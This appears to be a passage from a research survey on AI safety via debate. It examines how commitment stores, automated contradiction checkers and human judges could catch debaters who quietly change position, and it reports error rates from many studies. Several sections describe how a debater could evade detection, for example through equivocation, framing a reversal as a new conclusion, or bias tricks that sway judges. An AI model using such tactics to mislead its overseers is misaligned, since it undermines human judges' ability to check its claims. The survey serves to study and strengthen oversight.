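PERSUASIO and CHAL both let the debater decide, at least in part, how its record changes. The system in *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates a debater's stance with a formula and then tells the debater the result.

One model extracts the arguments from each message. The system records whether each argument is for or against the proposition, how strong it is and who made it. The stance S runs from −1 (fully opposed) to +1 (fully in favour):

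L = Σ pᵢ ln(1 + sᵢγᵢ), and S = 2/(1 + e^(−L)) − 1

Here pᵢ is +1 for an argument in favour and −1 for one against, and sᵢ is its strength from 0 to 1. The weight γᵢ equals a for arguments the debater starts with and u for those that come up later. A debater with a high a is attached to its original view, and one with a high u is easily swayed by new arguments.

For example, a debater with a = 0.8 and u = 0.4 starts with three arguments in favour, each with a strength of 0.8, and a stance of 0.63. After its opponent makes two arguments with a strength of 0.9, its stance falls to 0.41, and anyone can trace the change to those two arguments.

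The settings had the intended effect. In 15-round debates about compulsory voting, GPT-4o-mini started with a stance of about +0.93. It finished at +0.81 when u was 0.2 and at −0.49 when u was 1. The debaters' language also matched their assigned stances. When another model estimated the stance from the text alone, its scores correlated with the assigned ones at 0.96.

Yang and colleagues then compared Belief Engine with asking models to reconsider their views after each message. In 150 debates, pairs of debaters started 1.5 points apart. With Belief Engine, they finished 0.53 apart on average. Models that only reconsidered finished 1.12 apart, or 1.02 if they could also look up earlier arguments. Belief Engine's formula makes debaters move towards the evidence they have accepted, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that they were more accurate.

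Belief Engine could help separate some causes of inconsistency. If a debater's text became more favourable to its opponent while its calculated stance stayed the same, the arguments on record would not explain the change, and drift would be a more likely cause. However, Yang and colleagues say the stance shows how their rule works, not how a model would form beliefs without it.

It also has a step called "conflict resolution", which compares arguments on the same side and sets aside the weaker of two that are nearly identical, so that repeating a point doesn't count twice. The step is less useful for finding contradictions than its name suggests, because a claim and its negation can both stay in the record, where the formula weighs one against the other. Black and Hunter's inquiry agents treat conflicting evidence in a similar way.

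A single stance number also doesn't show the changes that matter most in AI debate, where most debaters have to keep the same answer throughout. A debater could support that answer with one claim and later with another that contradicts it, and Belief Engine might give the same stance both times.

### Making disagreements explicit

Several other recent systems use records or labelled moves in multi-agent debate, where a group of models discusses a problem to improve its answer. The goal is usually agreement, and there may be no judge. *TRACE* (2026) warns that the theoretical guarantees for debate do not extend to ordinary discussions of this kind, and that agreement between similar models is weak evidence that they are right.

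Requiring debaters to use a fixed format can make their concessions clear. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) describes a protocol for medical questions in which a debater must say whether it agrees with, disagrees with or extends a specific claim by another debater, and give a one-sentence reason. If it disagrees, it must offer grounds of its own. It may change its answer only if it has seen better grounds or found a factual error in its reasoning. The protocol is a response to free-form debates in which models reached the same answer for incompatible reasons. In AI debate, a program could copy these labels into a commitment store without having to infer whether "you might be right" was a concession. A debater could still choose the wrong label, so the judge would need to see the original words too.

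*HEDGE* (2026) includes a move for revising a position. When one model refutes another, the main debate pauses while they try to agree on an interpretation or settle the disagreement explicitly. The system then saves only a summary of the outcome. This procedure resembles a resolution demand, except that the conflict is between two speakers instead of within one speaker's commitments. A judge who wants to know which side changed its position may not be able to tell from the summary.

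*Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (2026) tests a system that keeps more of this information. The system extracts facts from each turn, links each fact to the turn it came from, and gives it a trust score, which is lower if the fact contradicts others in the record. It can then show the debaters either all the competing claims, with their sources and a note of which ones later claims have replaced, or only the most trusted claim. Showing all the competing claims worked better. Showing only the most trusted claim would be even worse for a judge, because it would remove one half of any contradiction.

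## How would a commitment store catch a change of position, and how often would it err?

A program that alerts the judge when a debater contradicts itself has to turn the debater's statements into entries in the commitment store and then compare them. Researchers have tested most of the steps involved, but mainly on chats, workplace policies and tax cases rather than debates. Their results suggest that such a program would catch most direct contradictions but miss many that depend on an unstated premise. In a long debate, its false alarms could easily outnumber the real contradictions.

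### From a debater's turn to an alarm

Suppose two debaters, Ann and Ben, disagree about whether a change to an online shop's code is safe. A function in the code receives `orders`, a list of a customer's past orders. The change adds a line that gets the customer's currency from `orders[0]`, the first order in the list. The code is in Python, so this line crashes if the list is empty.

Ben says that the list can be empty. Ann, who is defending the change, replies in turn 2: "Yes, it can be, for someone who has just signed up, but that's rare." A program could record this reply and use it later in six steps:

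1. It splits the turn into statements. Ann has made two: the list can be empty for new customers, and this is rare.
2. It labels each move. Ann's first statement accepts what Ben said, so it is a concession, and her second is a claim.
3. It replaces words like "it" with what they refer to and writes out any conditions. The concession becomes "`orders` can be empty when the function runs, if the customer has just signed up."
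4. It adds the statements to Ann's store, along with their labels, the turn number and her exact words.
5. Whenever Ann makes a new statement, it tests that statement against the store.
6. If it finds a conflict, it shows the judge both quotations.

A mistake in step 3 could easily cause a false alarm. If the store recorded only "the list is empty", the program would flag a contradiction when Ann mentioned that the list had three orders in a test. There is no contradiction, because a list that can be empty doesn't have to be empty every time.

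### Four ways to go back on a concession

In turn 9, Ann relies on the list having a first order. She could do this in at least four ways:

| Version | What Ann says in turn 9 | Does the store catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flat denial | "That list always has at least one order in it." | Yes |
| Conflict through a further premise | "The new line can't crash. It only reads the first order." | Only if the program also knows that reading the first item of an empty list causes a crash |
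| Equivocation | "The line above already deals with empty input." | No |
| Open retraction | "I was wrong about new customers. Signing up creates a first order, so the list is never empty." | The change is in the store's history, but there is no contradiction to report |

In the second version, a language model could probably state correctly how Python treats empty lists. But the program still couldn't establish that Ann has contradicted herself, because both of her statements are true if an earlier line makes the function stop whenever the list is empty. Ben could make a resolution demand, asking Ann what the new line does when the list is empty. The judge could also run the function on an empty list.

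In the third version, the line above checks whether `orders` is `None`, Python's value for a missing list. A list with no orders passes this check, and the next line crashes. Ann first used "empty" for a list with no orders and now uses it for a missing list. Her store contains no contradiction, as with "between" in the debate about primes. Ben would have to ask whether "empty input" includes a list with no orders, preferably by cross-examining a copy of Ann that hasn't seen the later turns.

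In the fourth version, the program should remove the concession, add the new claim and flag nothing. If it misclassifies the retraction as an ordinary claim, it will leave the concession in place and flag Ann for a flat denial. *SKG-Eval* (2026), a method for scoring chatbots, is designed to avoid this kind of error by separating a model's inconsistencies from a user's explicit revisions. Its diagnostic test contains only six conversations, too few to estimate reliably how often the method would work.

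Research on contradictions in dialogue has mostly concerned chatbots. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) reviews this work, including datasets such as Dialogue NLI (2019), for comparing pairs of sentences, and DECODE (2021), for detecting whether the last utterance contradicts the earlier conversation. The paper studies users whose new requests conflict with earlier ones that still apply, and who give no sign of having changed their minds. A debater who changes position without saying so creates the same kind of conflict.

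### Errors in splitting and labelling

*VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) describes a fact-checking system for chatbots that splits turns into claims, resolves references and keeps a running store. The splitting step also extracts what a speaker takes for granted. For example, it splits "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" into one claim about embroidery and another about what the speaker knew.

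To evaluate the system, three linguistics students corrected a model's lists of claims for 227 turns, which averaged 3.9 claims each. The students' corrected lists matched each other with an F1 of 0.86 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines precision (the share of listed items that are correct) with recall (the share of correct items that are listed). All three students started from the same lists, so they would probably have agreed less if they had split the turns into claims themselves.

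The splitting step needs the earlier conversation. Without it, the accuracy of the whole system on one dataset fell from 81.7% to 77.2%.

The closest evidence on labelling comes from PERSUASIO, the debate platform whose rankings the previous section describes. Robinson and colleagues tested three models on 60 sentences, about ten for each of the platform's six moves. The models' macro-F1, the average of the six moves' F1 scores, was between 0.60 and 0.62.

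Much of the error came from confusing "why" with "question". When Robinson and colleagues left out the "why" sentences, GPT-4o's score rose to between 0.76 and 0.78. This confusion wouldn't damage a commitment store, because neither move changes its contents. GPT-4o's score on the other four moves alone is more relevant, but was still only 0.74 to 0.76.

The harm from these remaining errors depends on which moves the model confuses. Claims and reasons both add statements to the store, so mistaking one for the other matters little. Mistaking a claim for a retraction could delete an entry that the debater later contradicts, so the contradiction would be missed, while the reverse mistake could flag a contradiction where none exists. A test with about ten retractions is too small to show how often either mistake happens.

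Labelling whole sentences, as PERSUASIO does, also causes errors. Ann's reply in turn 2 is one sentence containing both a concession and a claim, so one of them would get the wrong label. Splitting sentences into statements before labelling avoids this.

Small errors add up because the program must correctly split, label and interpret both the earlier statement and the later one, and then recognise that they conflict. If each of these seven operations succeeded 90% of the time and the errors were independent, the program would catch only about 48% of contradictions (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

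### Reading the store and reading the transcript

Lewis and colleagues' results suggest that a program loses even more than this if it sees only the store. They tested models on 500 conversations, in half of which a speaker contradicted something they had said earlier. The table gives the F1 for finding the contradictions under four conditions:

| Model | Store only | Transcript, with the new turn split into claims | The same, plus the store | Transcript and a direct question |
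|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

With only the store, GPT-5 found 15% of the contradictions. Lewis and colleagues attribute this to claims losing their context outside the conversation. For example, if a speaker's brother lives out of town in one claim and in the city in another, the speaker might have two brothers. Another cause may be that their store leaves out claims that lack evidence in a reference document. A commitment store would keep those claims, so it might find more contradictions.

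Adding the store to the transcript made almost no difference to GPT-5 but helped the four weaker models. This is encouraging for debate, where the judge is weaker than the debaters. It also suggests that a store works best as an index to the transcript rather than a replacement for it. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B, which scored highest when simply asked whether there was a contradiction, because it answered "yes" to nearly everything. Only 52% of the conversations it flagged contained a contradiction.

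### Flat contradictions and hidden premises

A model may miss an explicit contradiction if its task is something other than finding one. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) gave six models descriptions of taxpayers, 108 of which contained planted contradictions. In one description, a couple filed their taxes both jointly and separately.

When Sadowski and Chudziak asked six models to calculate the tax, the four that did best on ordinary cases declined to answer at most 15% of the contradictory ones. They usually gave the figure they would have given without the contradiction. But when asked to check the facts instead, each of the six models flagged 68% to 83% of the contradictions and wrongly reported contradictions in 0% to 5.5% of the ordinary cases.

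Asking for the same calculation three times and looking for disagreements worked much less well, finding only 11% to 35% of the contradictions among the four best models. A debate system should therefore treat checking for contradictions and choosing a winner as separate tasks.

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) reports a similar failure in open-weight models. Models trained to follow instructions almost never reported a contradiction planted in a chain of reasoning, even with 24 to 27 billion parameters. They seemed to treat the task as completing the chain. Models trained for reasoning did better, but none reached the benchmark's 95% threshold.

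In the tax cases, success also depended heavily on the kind of contradiction. The four best models caught:

- 95% to 97% of conflicts about whether a couple filed jointly or separately.
- 78% to 83% of conflicts about whether someone was married.
- 30% to 59% of conflicts about dependents, such as a taxpayer who has a child but "no dependents".

The last kind resembles the second version of Ann's argument. A child counts as a dependent only under certain conditions, such as age, so both statements may be true. Sadowski and Chudziak think some of the models' apparent misses were in fact correct answers for this reason. A program would probably catch Ann's flat denial but might reasonably return an uncertain result for her claim that the new line can't crash.

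People don't always agree on what counts as inconsistent either. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a Llama model judged whether each line of a conversation was consistent with the speaker's earlier lines. The model agreed with human raters 90% to 94% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other only about 70% of the time across several kinds of consistency.

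The model's rate of agreement with people may be high partly because most lines were consistent, so a judge that never found a contradiction would also agree with people fairly often. Abdulhai and colleagues also warn that their measures may penalise justified changes of view, and an honest debater's corrections could be penalised in the same way.

### Quoting the right sentences

Even when a program correctly detects a contradiction, it may show the judge the wrong sentences. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, gave GPT-4o documents averaging about 38 sentences. When asked directly, the model flagged 76% of the documents with a planted contradiction, but also 40% of those without one. It quoted the planted sentence in only 54% of the contradictory documents.

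A commitment store can reduce this problem because it keeps the debater's exact words with each entry. Once the program finds two conflicting entries, it can look up the quotations without asking a model to find them again. The judge should also see the sentences around each quotation, since they may contain a condition or an exception.

Newer models may well do better than GPT-4o on this test. But a false-alarm rate far below 40% can still be too high if a program makes enough comparisons.

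### Why a 1% error rate is too high

Suppose a debater has 40 statements in its store and adds five new ones in each of 20 turns. For simplicity, assume the program compares each new statement with 40 old ones. The program makes 40 × 5 × 20 = 4,000 comparisons. If it wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of them, it raises 40 false alarms. If the debater really contradicted itself once, at most one alarm in 41 is correct.

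The result is similar if the store starts empty. After 20 turns, it contains 100 statements, which form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. To average no more than one false alarm per debate, the program could wrongly flag only about 0.02% of those pairs.

Short debates have far fewer pairs. A debate with three turns of five statements each has 15 statements and 105 pairs, so a 1% error rate produces about one false alarm. A fairly poor checker might therefore be good enough for debates as short as Carro and colleagues'.

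The 1% rate is an assumption, but measurements from a different kind of text come close to it. Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, looked for contradictions in 100 workplace policies from a local government. The policies contained 1,755 clauses, including clauses that the researchers had written to create 100 contradictions. The system worked in two stages:

1. It selected about 31,000 pairs of clauses on similar subjects, and GPT-5 mini screened them. The screening kept 92 of the 100 planted contradictions and raised 214 false alarms, a rate of 0.7%.
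2. GPT-5.1 reread each remaining pair together with the five clauses before and after each clause. This left 76 planted contradictions and five false alarms.

The surrounding text made a large difference. When GPT-5.1 was given only the two clauses, it kept 81 planted contradictions but raised 29 false alarms. Policies often state a general rule in one clause and an exception in the next, so without the exception, a rule can seem to conflict with another part of the policies.

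The false-alarm figures are somewhat too low, because Sami and colleagues didn't count flagged pairs that matched a planted clause with an unrelated one. Including the 184 such pairs left after the screening would raise its false-alarm rate to about 1.3%. On a set of university regulations, the screening raised 506 false alarms from about 21,700 pairs, or 2.3%, and the second stage reduced them to six.

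A program could also ask a model directly whether the transcript contains a contradiction, instead of comparing pairs. In Lewis and colleagues' test, GPT-5 caught 87% of the contradictions this way and wrongly flagged 20 of the 250 consistent conversations, or 8%. The program could ask this question once per turn.

If the same rates applied to the 20-turn debate, the methods would compare as follows:

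| Method | Initial checks | Expected false alarms | Chance of catching one real contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare every pair, with an assumed error rate of 1% | 4,000 | 40 | Depends on the checker |
| Compare pairs, then recheck them in context, at Sami and colleagues' rates for the local government | 4,000 | 0.6 | 76% |
| Ask about the whole transcript once per turn, at GPT-5's rates | 20 | 1.6 | 87% |

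These estimates are rough because they come from policies and casual chats, which don't contain deliberate attempts to avoid detection. Debaters are trying to win, so they might make such attempts. Error rates also vary with the kind of text. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports that in tests of conflicting evidence, GPT-5.4-mini's false-alarm rate ranged from 0.3% on one dataset to 10.5% on another. Designers would need to measure error rates on debates before trusting any of these methods.

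Sami and colleagues' results also suggest that the program would miss some contradictions. The models they tested found between 82% and 94% of the local government's planted contradictions when both clauses were in the same policy, but only 55% to 59% when they were in different policies. When GPT-5.1 rejected a real contradiction, it usually treated the clauses as applying to different situations. A debater could encourage the same mistake by describing the situation differently the second time.

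The way a program counts contradictions can also make false alarms more common. Abdulhai and colleagues' measure counts a line as inconsistent if it conflicts with any earlier line by the same speaker. Each new line is compared with more earlier lines, so false alarms would make an honest debater look less consistent the longer it talked. If each comparison has a 1% chance of wrongly finding a conflict, and these errors are independent, the 60th line has about a 45% chance of a false alarm (1 − 0.99⁵⁹ ≈ 0.45).

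### Conflicts among three or more statements

Suppose Ann makes these three statements at different points in the debate:

- New customers have no orders.
- The shop runs this function for every customer.
- The function never receives an empty list.

Any two of these statements can be true together. For example, new customers may have no orders and the function may never receive an empty list, as long as the shop doesn't run the function for new customers. But if the shop has any new customers, the three statements can't all be true. A program that compares statements only in pairs will miss this conflict. Olga's statements about airbags and safety in the earlier example conflict in the same way.

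Comparing statements in groups of three would find Ann's contradiction, but it takes many more checks. A store of 40 statements contains 780 pairs, and the program would have to test each new statement against every pair. Testing 100 new statements would take 78,000 checks and produce 780 false alarms at an error rate of 1%. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) describes the same growth for documents, where N documents require N(N − 1)/2 checks for pairs and N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6 for groups of three.

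Even this wouldn't find every contradiction. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes sets of statements that conflict only when all of them are taken together. One example works like a row of lights, where each statement says whether a light is in the same state as the one before it or the opposite state, and a final statement says that the last light matches the first. The statements are consistent only if the number of "opposites" is even. If any one statement is removed, the rest are always consistent.

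A program therefore has to test the store as a whole. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) concludes that language models lack this ability and trains a separate network for the task. He et al. had more success using language models in a search. The model first judges whether the whole set is consistent. If it isn't, the search splits the set in half and keeps narrowing it until it finds a minimal conflict, a group of statements that becomes consistent if any one is removed.

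When the conflicting statements are split between the two halves, the search keeps one half as background while it narrows down the other. Otherwise it would miss Ann's contradiction whenever her three statements weren't all in the same half.

If the model never made a mistake, finding a conflict among k of n statements would take on the order of k log n questions. For three statements among 100, that is about 20 questions (3 × log₂ 100 ≈ 20), whereas checking every group of three would take 161,700. But one wrong answer can send the search in the wrong direction.

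He and colleagues tested this search on sets of about 30 claims. The goal was to remove contradictions while keeping as many valid claims as possible. On one dataset, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57% of the valid claims when it tried to fix the whole set at once, and 97% with the search. The search would be useful in a debate because the judge needs to see which statements conflict. However, all the planted contradictions in this dataset were between two claims, so the result doesn't show that the method can find conflicts like Ann's.

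### What translation into logic adds and costs

If a program translates the statements into logical formulas, a solver can test them all together. It finds any conflict that follows from the formulas, however many statements are involved. Let N(c) mean that c is a new customer, E(c) that c's list of orders is empty, and F(c) that the shop runs the function for c. Ann's statements become:

- For every c, if N(c) then E(c).
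- For every c, F(c).
- For every c, if F(c) then not E(c).

A solver would report that these formulas are consistent, because they can all be true in a shop with no new customers. It would find the contradiction only if someone added the premise that at least one new customer exists. People fill in premises like this automatically, and a language model reading Ann's prose probably would too, but someone has to write them down for a solver. The judge should be able to see these added premises, because Ann never stated them.

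The translation can also be wrong. If a model translates 95% of statements correctly, about five of the 100 formulas in a long debate would be wrong. The three formulas needed to expose Ann's contradiction would all be right about 86% of the time (0.95³ ≈ 0.86). Any of the wrong formulas could create a false contradiction, and the solver's proof would make it look certain, even though the proof would only show that the formulas conflict, not that they represent her words correctly.

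The 95% figure is an illustration, as none of the studies described here measures how accurately models translate debaters' prose into logic. Symbolic checkers for open-ended claims are often impractical to build, according to He and colleagues, so they used a language model to judge consistency. Logic may be more practical in technical subjects with precise terms. Sami and colleagues mention ALICE, a system that combines formal logic with a language model to find contradictions in software requirements. Its developers found that the model worked better with explicit constraints on its reasoning.

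A program could catch some translation errors by restating each formula in plain words to the debater right after the debater makes the statement. If Ann had to confirm in turn 2 that "empty" means "contains no orders", she would find it harder to use "empty" to mean a missing list in turn 9. Confirming every statement would take time, so the program might ask only about concessions and the claims that a debater's answer depends on.

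## Do judges notice when a debater contradicts itself?

Judges probably miss many contradictions unless somebody points them out. None of the studies cited here measures how many planted self-contradictions judges find in AI debates, so the evidence comes from related tasks. Annotators have rated how consistent debaters' reasons are, readers have looked for planted contradictions in short texts, and mock jurors have watched witnesses change their stories. Readers often miss contradictions even when they are looking for them. Jurors react strongly when a lawyer points out a contradiction, but also when testimony changes in ways that reveal little about whether the witness is right.

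### Ratings of consistency

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from the 51 debates that de Wynter and Yuan collected. Five professional annotators read the transcripts without knowing that some of the speakers were AI systems. They picked out the arguments in each turn and rated each one on seven questions. One question was whether the speaker's reasons were consistent with each other and with the point the speaker was making. They gave a 2 if all the reasons were consistent, a 1 if some were and a 0 if none were.

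The annotators largely agreed with each other. Their average weighted kappa was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That average covers all seven questions, so agreement about consistency alone could have been higher or lower.

Four AI models from 2024 and early 2025 rated the same transcripts. On the consistency question, their agreement with the annotators, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.0 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5 to 0.61 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o gave the same rating as the annotators 81% of the time, but that figure overstates how well it judged consistency. If people rated 80 out of 100 arguments as fully consistent, a model that gave every argument the top rating would match them 80% of the time and have a kappa of 0. De Wynter and Yuan found that the models tended to overuse a single rating.

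A judge that notices an inconsistency also has to let it affect the verdict. Each rater gave every argument between −2 and 2 points and separately named a winner. The human annotators chose the speaker they had given more points in 73% of cases. The models did so in 55% of cases on average, with o3-mini at 37% and DeepSeek R1 at 35%. Phi-3.5 had the highest rate of any model, at 71%, but its ratings of consistency agreed with people's no better than chance, so a judge's verdicts can match its scores even when those scores are unreliable.

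Part of the gap may come from the instructions. The models had to choose the winner by persuasiveness, refutation of the other side and quality of responses, and the instructions didn't mention consistency. Prasad and Nguyen instead prompted their AI judges to identify contradictions within each side's case. An instruction like this probably matters, because the models in Sadowski and Chudziak's tax experiment found far more contradictions when asked to look for them.

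These ratings measure something narrower than whether debaters keep their commitments. Ann, the debater who conceded that a list could be empty and later denied it, could still get a 2 if her reasons for the denial all supported it. De Wynter and Yuan planted no contradictions, so nobody knows how many there were to find. The crowdworkers in the PERSUASIO study could not have noticed a change like Ann's because they saw only short excerpts.

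### Planted tricks in detective debates

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, did plant flaws in AI debates, although the flaws were not contradictions. Two AI debaters argued over who was guilty in a detective story that the judge had not read. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most versions, the researchers had one debater use one of four tricks:

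- It built its case around the framing from its opening speech.
- It repeatedly used a logical fallacy, such as a straw man or a false dilemma.
- It used technical or legal jargon.
- It used more words than it needed.

Each of 369 people judged one debate and then answered questions about whether they had noticed biased arguing. The results were as follows:

| Debate | Judges who reported bias | Judges who identified the right side | Judges who identified the right trick |
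|---|---|---|---|
| No trick | 48.6% | – | – |
| Any trick | 55.2% | 29.6% | 11.1% |
| Fallacy | 53.9% | 23.7% | 7.9% |

Judges reported bias almost as often in debates without a fallacy as in debates with one. In the debates with a fallacy, 41 of the 76 judges reported bias, but only 18 of them attributed it to the right debater.

The tricks moved verdicts towards the debater who used them by 8.6 percentage points on average. Judges who correctly identified which debater had used a trick chose that debater less often than other judges did (48% compared with 63%). But they were no better at finding the culprit (52% accuracy compared with 51%). This makes sense because debaters on the correct and incorrect sides used tricks equally often, and distrusting a debater who uses one is a mistake when that debater is right.

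Of the 242 judges who explained their verdicts in writing afterwards, only nine relied mainly on a contradiction or inconsistency in a story or testimony, and all nine were right. Eight of the nine had judged a debate with a trick, and only two of those eight sided with the debater who used it, compared with 63% of the other judges who gave explanations. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that attention to logical structure helps. But all nine had judged the easiest of the four stories, on which 72% of judges were right.

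The explanations cannot show how many contradictions judges missed. The debaters had to keep to the facts of the story, so there may have been few contradictions, and some judges may have noticed one without mentioning it. The researchers also kept only tricks that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models, so these may be more effective than most.

### Readers who miss contradictions

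Psychologists have planted contradictions in texts for decades. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) gave 94 students short texts on subjects such as the Black Death and media politics. They told the students to search for contradictions, went through a practice text with them, and let them reread each text as often as they liked. The two contradictory sentences were always next to each other at the end of the text.

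The texts were one or three paragraphs long. The researchers also varied how the second sentence presented the contradictory information. In the text on media politics, the first sentence says that confusion among voters may explain "the erratic changes" in their opinions. One version of the next sentence refers to "this stability", as if the text had already mentioned it. The other version presents stability as a new conclusion, ending with "thus stabilizing political opinions".

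| Length of text | How the text presents the contradictory information | Students who found the contradiction | Students who missed it but said they understood the text well |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | As already mentioned | 42 of 47 (89%) | 3 (6%) |
| One paragraph | As new | 32 of 47 (68%) | 7 (15%) |
| Three paragraphs | As already mentioned | 30 of 47 (64%) | 11 (23%) |
| Three paragraphs | As new | 18 of 47 (38%) | 24 (51%) |

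Glenberg and colleagues call the combination in the last column the illusion of knowing. They suggest that when a sentence refers to something as already known, readers look for the earlier statement and notice that it doesn't match, but when a sentence presents something as new, readers just add it to what they have read. Readers are also less likely to connect the two sentences in a longer text, because it contains more earlier material that the second sentence could relate to.

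This would help a debater who wanted to hide a change of position. Ann could present her denial as the conclusion of a new argument instead of referring to her earlier statement about empty lists. Her judge would also have a harder task than these students, because the two statements would be several turns apart.

Implied contradictions seem even harder to notice. In an earlier, unpublished study, Glenberg and colleagues gave readers a 1,600-word text in which one sentence contradicted something they could infer but the text never stated. Every reader missed the contradiction, and 95% were confident that they had understood the passage. However, nobody had told them to look for contradictions. Only about half felt sure that they had understood the middle of the text, so many may not have made the inference.

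### Remembering is not the same as noticing

Readers sometimes miss a contradiction even though they remember the earlier statement. In *Validation of illustrated texts*, Frick and Schüler (2026) showed 180 people 20 short stories, one sentence at a time. After each sentence, the readers pressed a key to say whether it was consistent with everything before it. In one story, two men in a park watch others play a card game. Several sentences later, one of the two men wants to go back to the chess game.

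The readers caught 57% of these contradictions. They wrongly flagged about 4% of the corresponding sentences in consistent stories and 1% to 2% of the sentences leading up to them.

After all 20 stories, the researchers asked about the original details, such as which game the men were playing. For contradictory stories without pictures, readers missed 44% of the contradictions, but only 22% of their answers left out the original detail. Even if all those memory failures occurred with missed contradictions, readers would still have picked out the original detail in about half of the cases where they missed the contradiction. Some may have guessed, but forgetting probably doesn't explain all the misses.

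Singer and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Text validation*. Their readers also missed nearly half of the contradictory sentences. When the researchers turned those sentences into explicit questions for readers in another experiment, accuracy on the contradictory items was statistically indistinguishable from accuracy on the consistent ones. So the earlier readers had probably stored the information they needed but failed to compare it with the new sentence.

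A commitment store that judges could consult would help when they forget what a debater said earlier. To help when they remember the earlier statement but don't compare it with the new one, the store would also have to prompt them at the right moment, for example by showing the question "Did Ann say earlier that this list can be empty?"

Readers can also notice something odd and explain it away. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, many readers missed contradictions in brief paragraphs. When asked later what they had read, many of them remembered one or neither of the two statements, or described them in a way that removed the conflict. The study attributes this to too much confidence in their overall interpretation of the text or in what they already believed. *Hidden conflicts* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2012) reports five studies in which people found an inconsistency harder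 to detect once they had thought of an explanation for it.

Debaters can supply such explanations themselves. If Ann said that by "empty" she had always meant a missing list, a judge who accepted this might no longer see a conflict. A resolution demand gives her a chance to say so, which is a reason to show the judge her original words next to her answer.

Knowing that an AI system wrote a text doesn't seem to help readers much in finding inconsistencies. Flores Cruz (2026), in *Detecting Error in AI-Generated Text*, told readers that a passage was by a person or by an AI system, or named no author. This had no significant effect on how many inconsistencies they found. In another experiment, readers found more inconsistencies when the words appeared at 100 words per minute than at 600. But at the slower speed they were also more likely to call any passage inconsistent, and they were no better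 at telling consistent passages from inconsistent ones.

Knowing about AI involvement may make people harder to persuade. De Wynter and Yuan played recordings of their debates to three groups of five listeners. The group that did not know AI was involved reported a change of opinion in 62% of responses, compared with about 34% in the two groups that knew. The groups that knew were more critical of the AI speakers' arguments, but the study did not test whether they noticed more contradictions.

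The debates in Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments were at most 600 words long, or around 50 sentences, which is about three times the length of one of Frick and Schüler's stories. In a debate of that length, a judge who checked every sentence as carefully as Frick and Schüler's readers did would have a 57% chance of catching a single contradiction and would wrongly flag between 0.5 and 1 sentence on average. Judges who also had to follow a technical argument and choose a winner would probably be less likely to catch the contradiction.

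### Witnesses who change their stories

Jurors in a criminal trial sometimes have to decide whether to believe a witness who contradicts an earlier statement. In Berman's *Effects of inconsistencies in eyewitness testimony on mock-juror decisionmaking* (1995), 200 students and 100 members of the public watched a 35-minute video of a robbery trial. The main evidence was an eyewitness who identified the defendant. The video had four versions, which differed only in how the witness answered four questions under cross-examination, such as whether the robber wore a gold chain.

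| What the witness did | Mock jurors who voted to convict |
|---|---|
| Gave consistent answers | 69% |
| Mentioned details that she had not told investigators | 37% |
| Contradicted what she had told investigators | 20% |
| Contradicted what she had said earlier in court | 20% |

Contradictions in a witness's testimony greatly reduced the conviction rate, and students and members of the public responded in much the same way. But the defence lawyer pointed out every inconsistency and asked the witness which version was right. The experiment therefore shows how jurors react to a contradiction once someone points it out, but not how many would have noticed it without help.

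Earlier experiments had mixed results. In one that Berman describes, a witness's conflicting descriptions of a robber's hair colour had no effect on verdicts. In another, contradictions in a written summary of a trial did not significantly change verdicts either, although they made a child witness seem less credible. The studies differed in so many ways that it is hard to tell why their results were mixed.

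Jurors also seem to pay little attention to whether a contradiction matters. Berman, Narby and Cutler (1995), in *Effects of Inconsistent Eyewitness Statements on Mock-Jurors' Evaluations of the Eyewitness*, varied whether the witness contradicted herself about central or peripheral details. Both kinds of contradiction hurt the prosecution's case about equally. A judge who reacted this way to an AI debate might treat a careless remark about how rare empty lists are as seriously as a reversal on whether they can occur at all.

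### How well inconsistency predicts error

When two statements contradict each other, at least one of them is false. It is harder to say whether a contradiction should make us doubt the speaker's other statements.

Helm and Chen (2025), in *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, review research suggesting that inconsistencies in a witness's testimony reveal "little or nothing" about the accuracy of the rest of it. Yet people find an account less believable even when its inconsistencies are minor.

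New details are a clearer case of overreaction. Krix, Sauerland and colleagues (2015) reported in *Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews* that witnesses often remember things in a later interview that they did not mention in an earlier one, and that these details are nearly as accurate as the ones they report both times. But in Berman's experiment, such details cut the conviction rate from 69% to 37%. Likewise, a debater who raises a new point late in a debate has not contradicted anything, so a program that keeps the debater's commitment store should not flag the point as a change of position.

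Some evidence points the other way. In *That's not what you said the first time*, people tried to recall the same items several times. Items they recalled inconsistently were less accurate than items they recalled every time. People who were more inconsistent were also less accurate overall, which supports the lawyer's tactic of using contradictions to discredit a witness's whole testimony. The paper cautions that this finding needs to be repeated under other conditions, including in tests of eyewitness memory.

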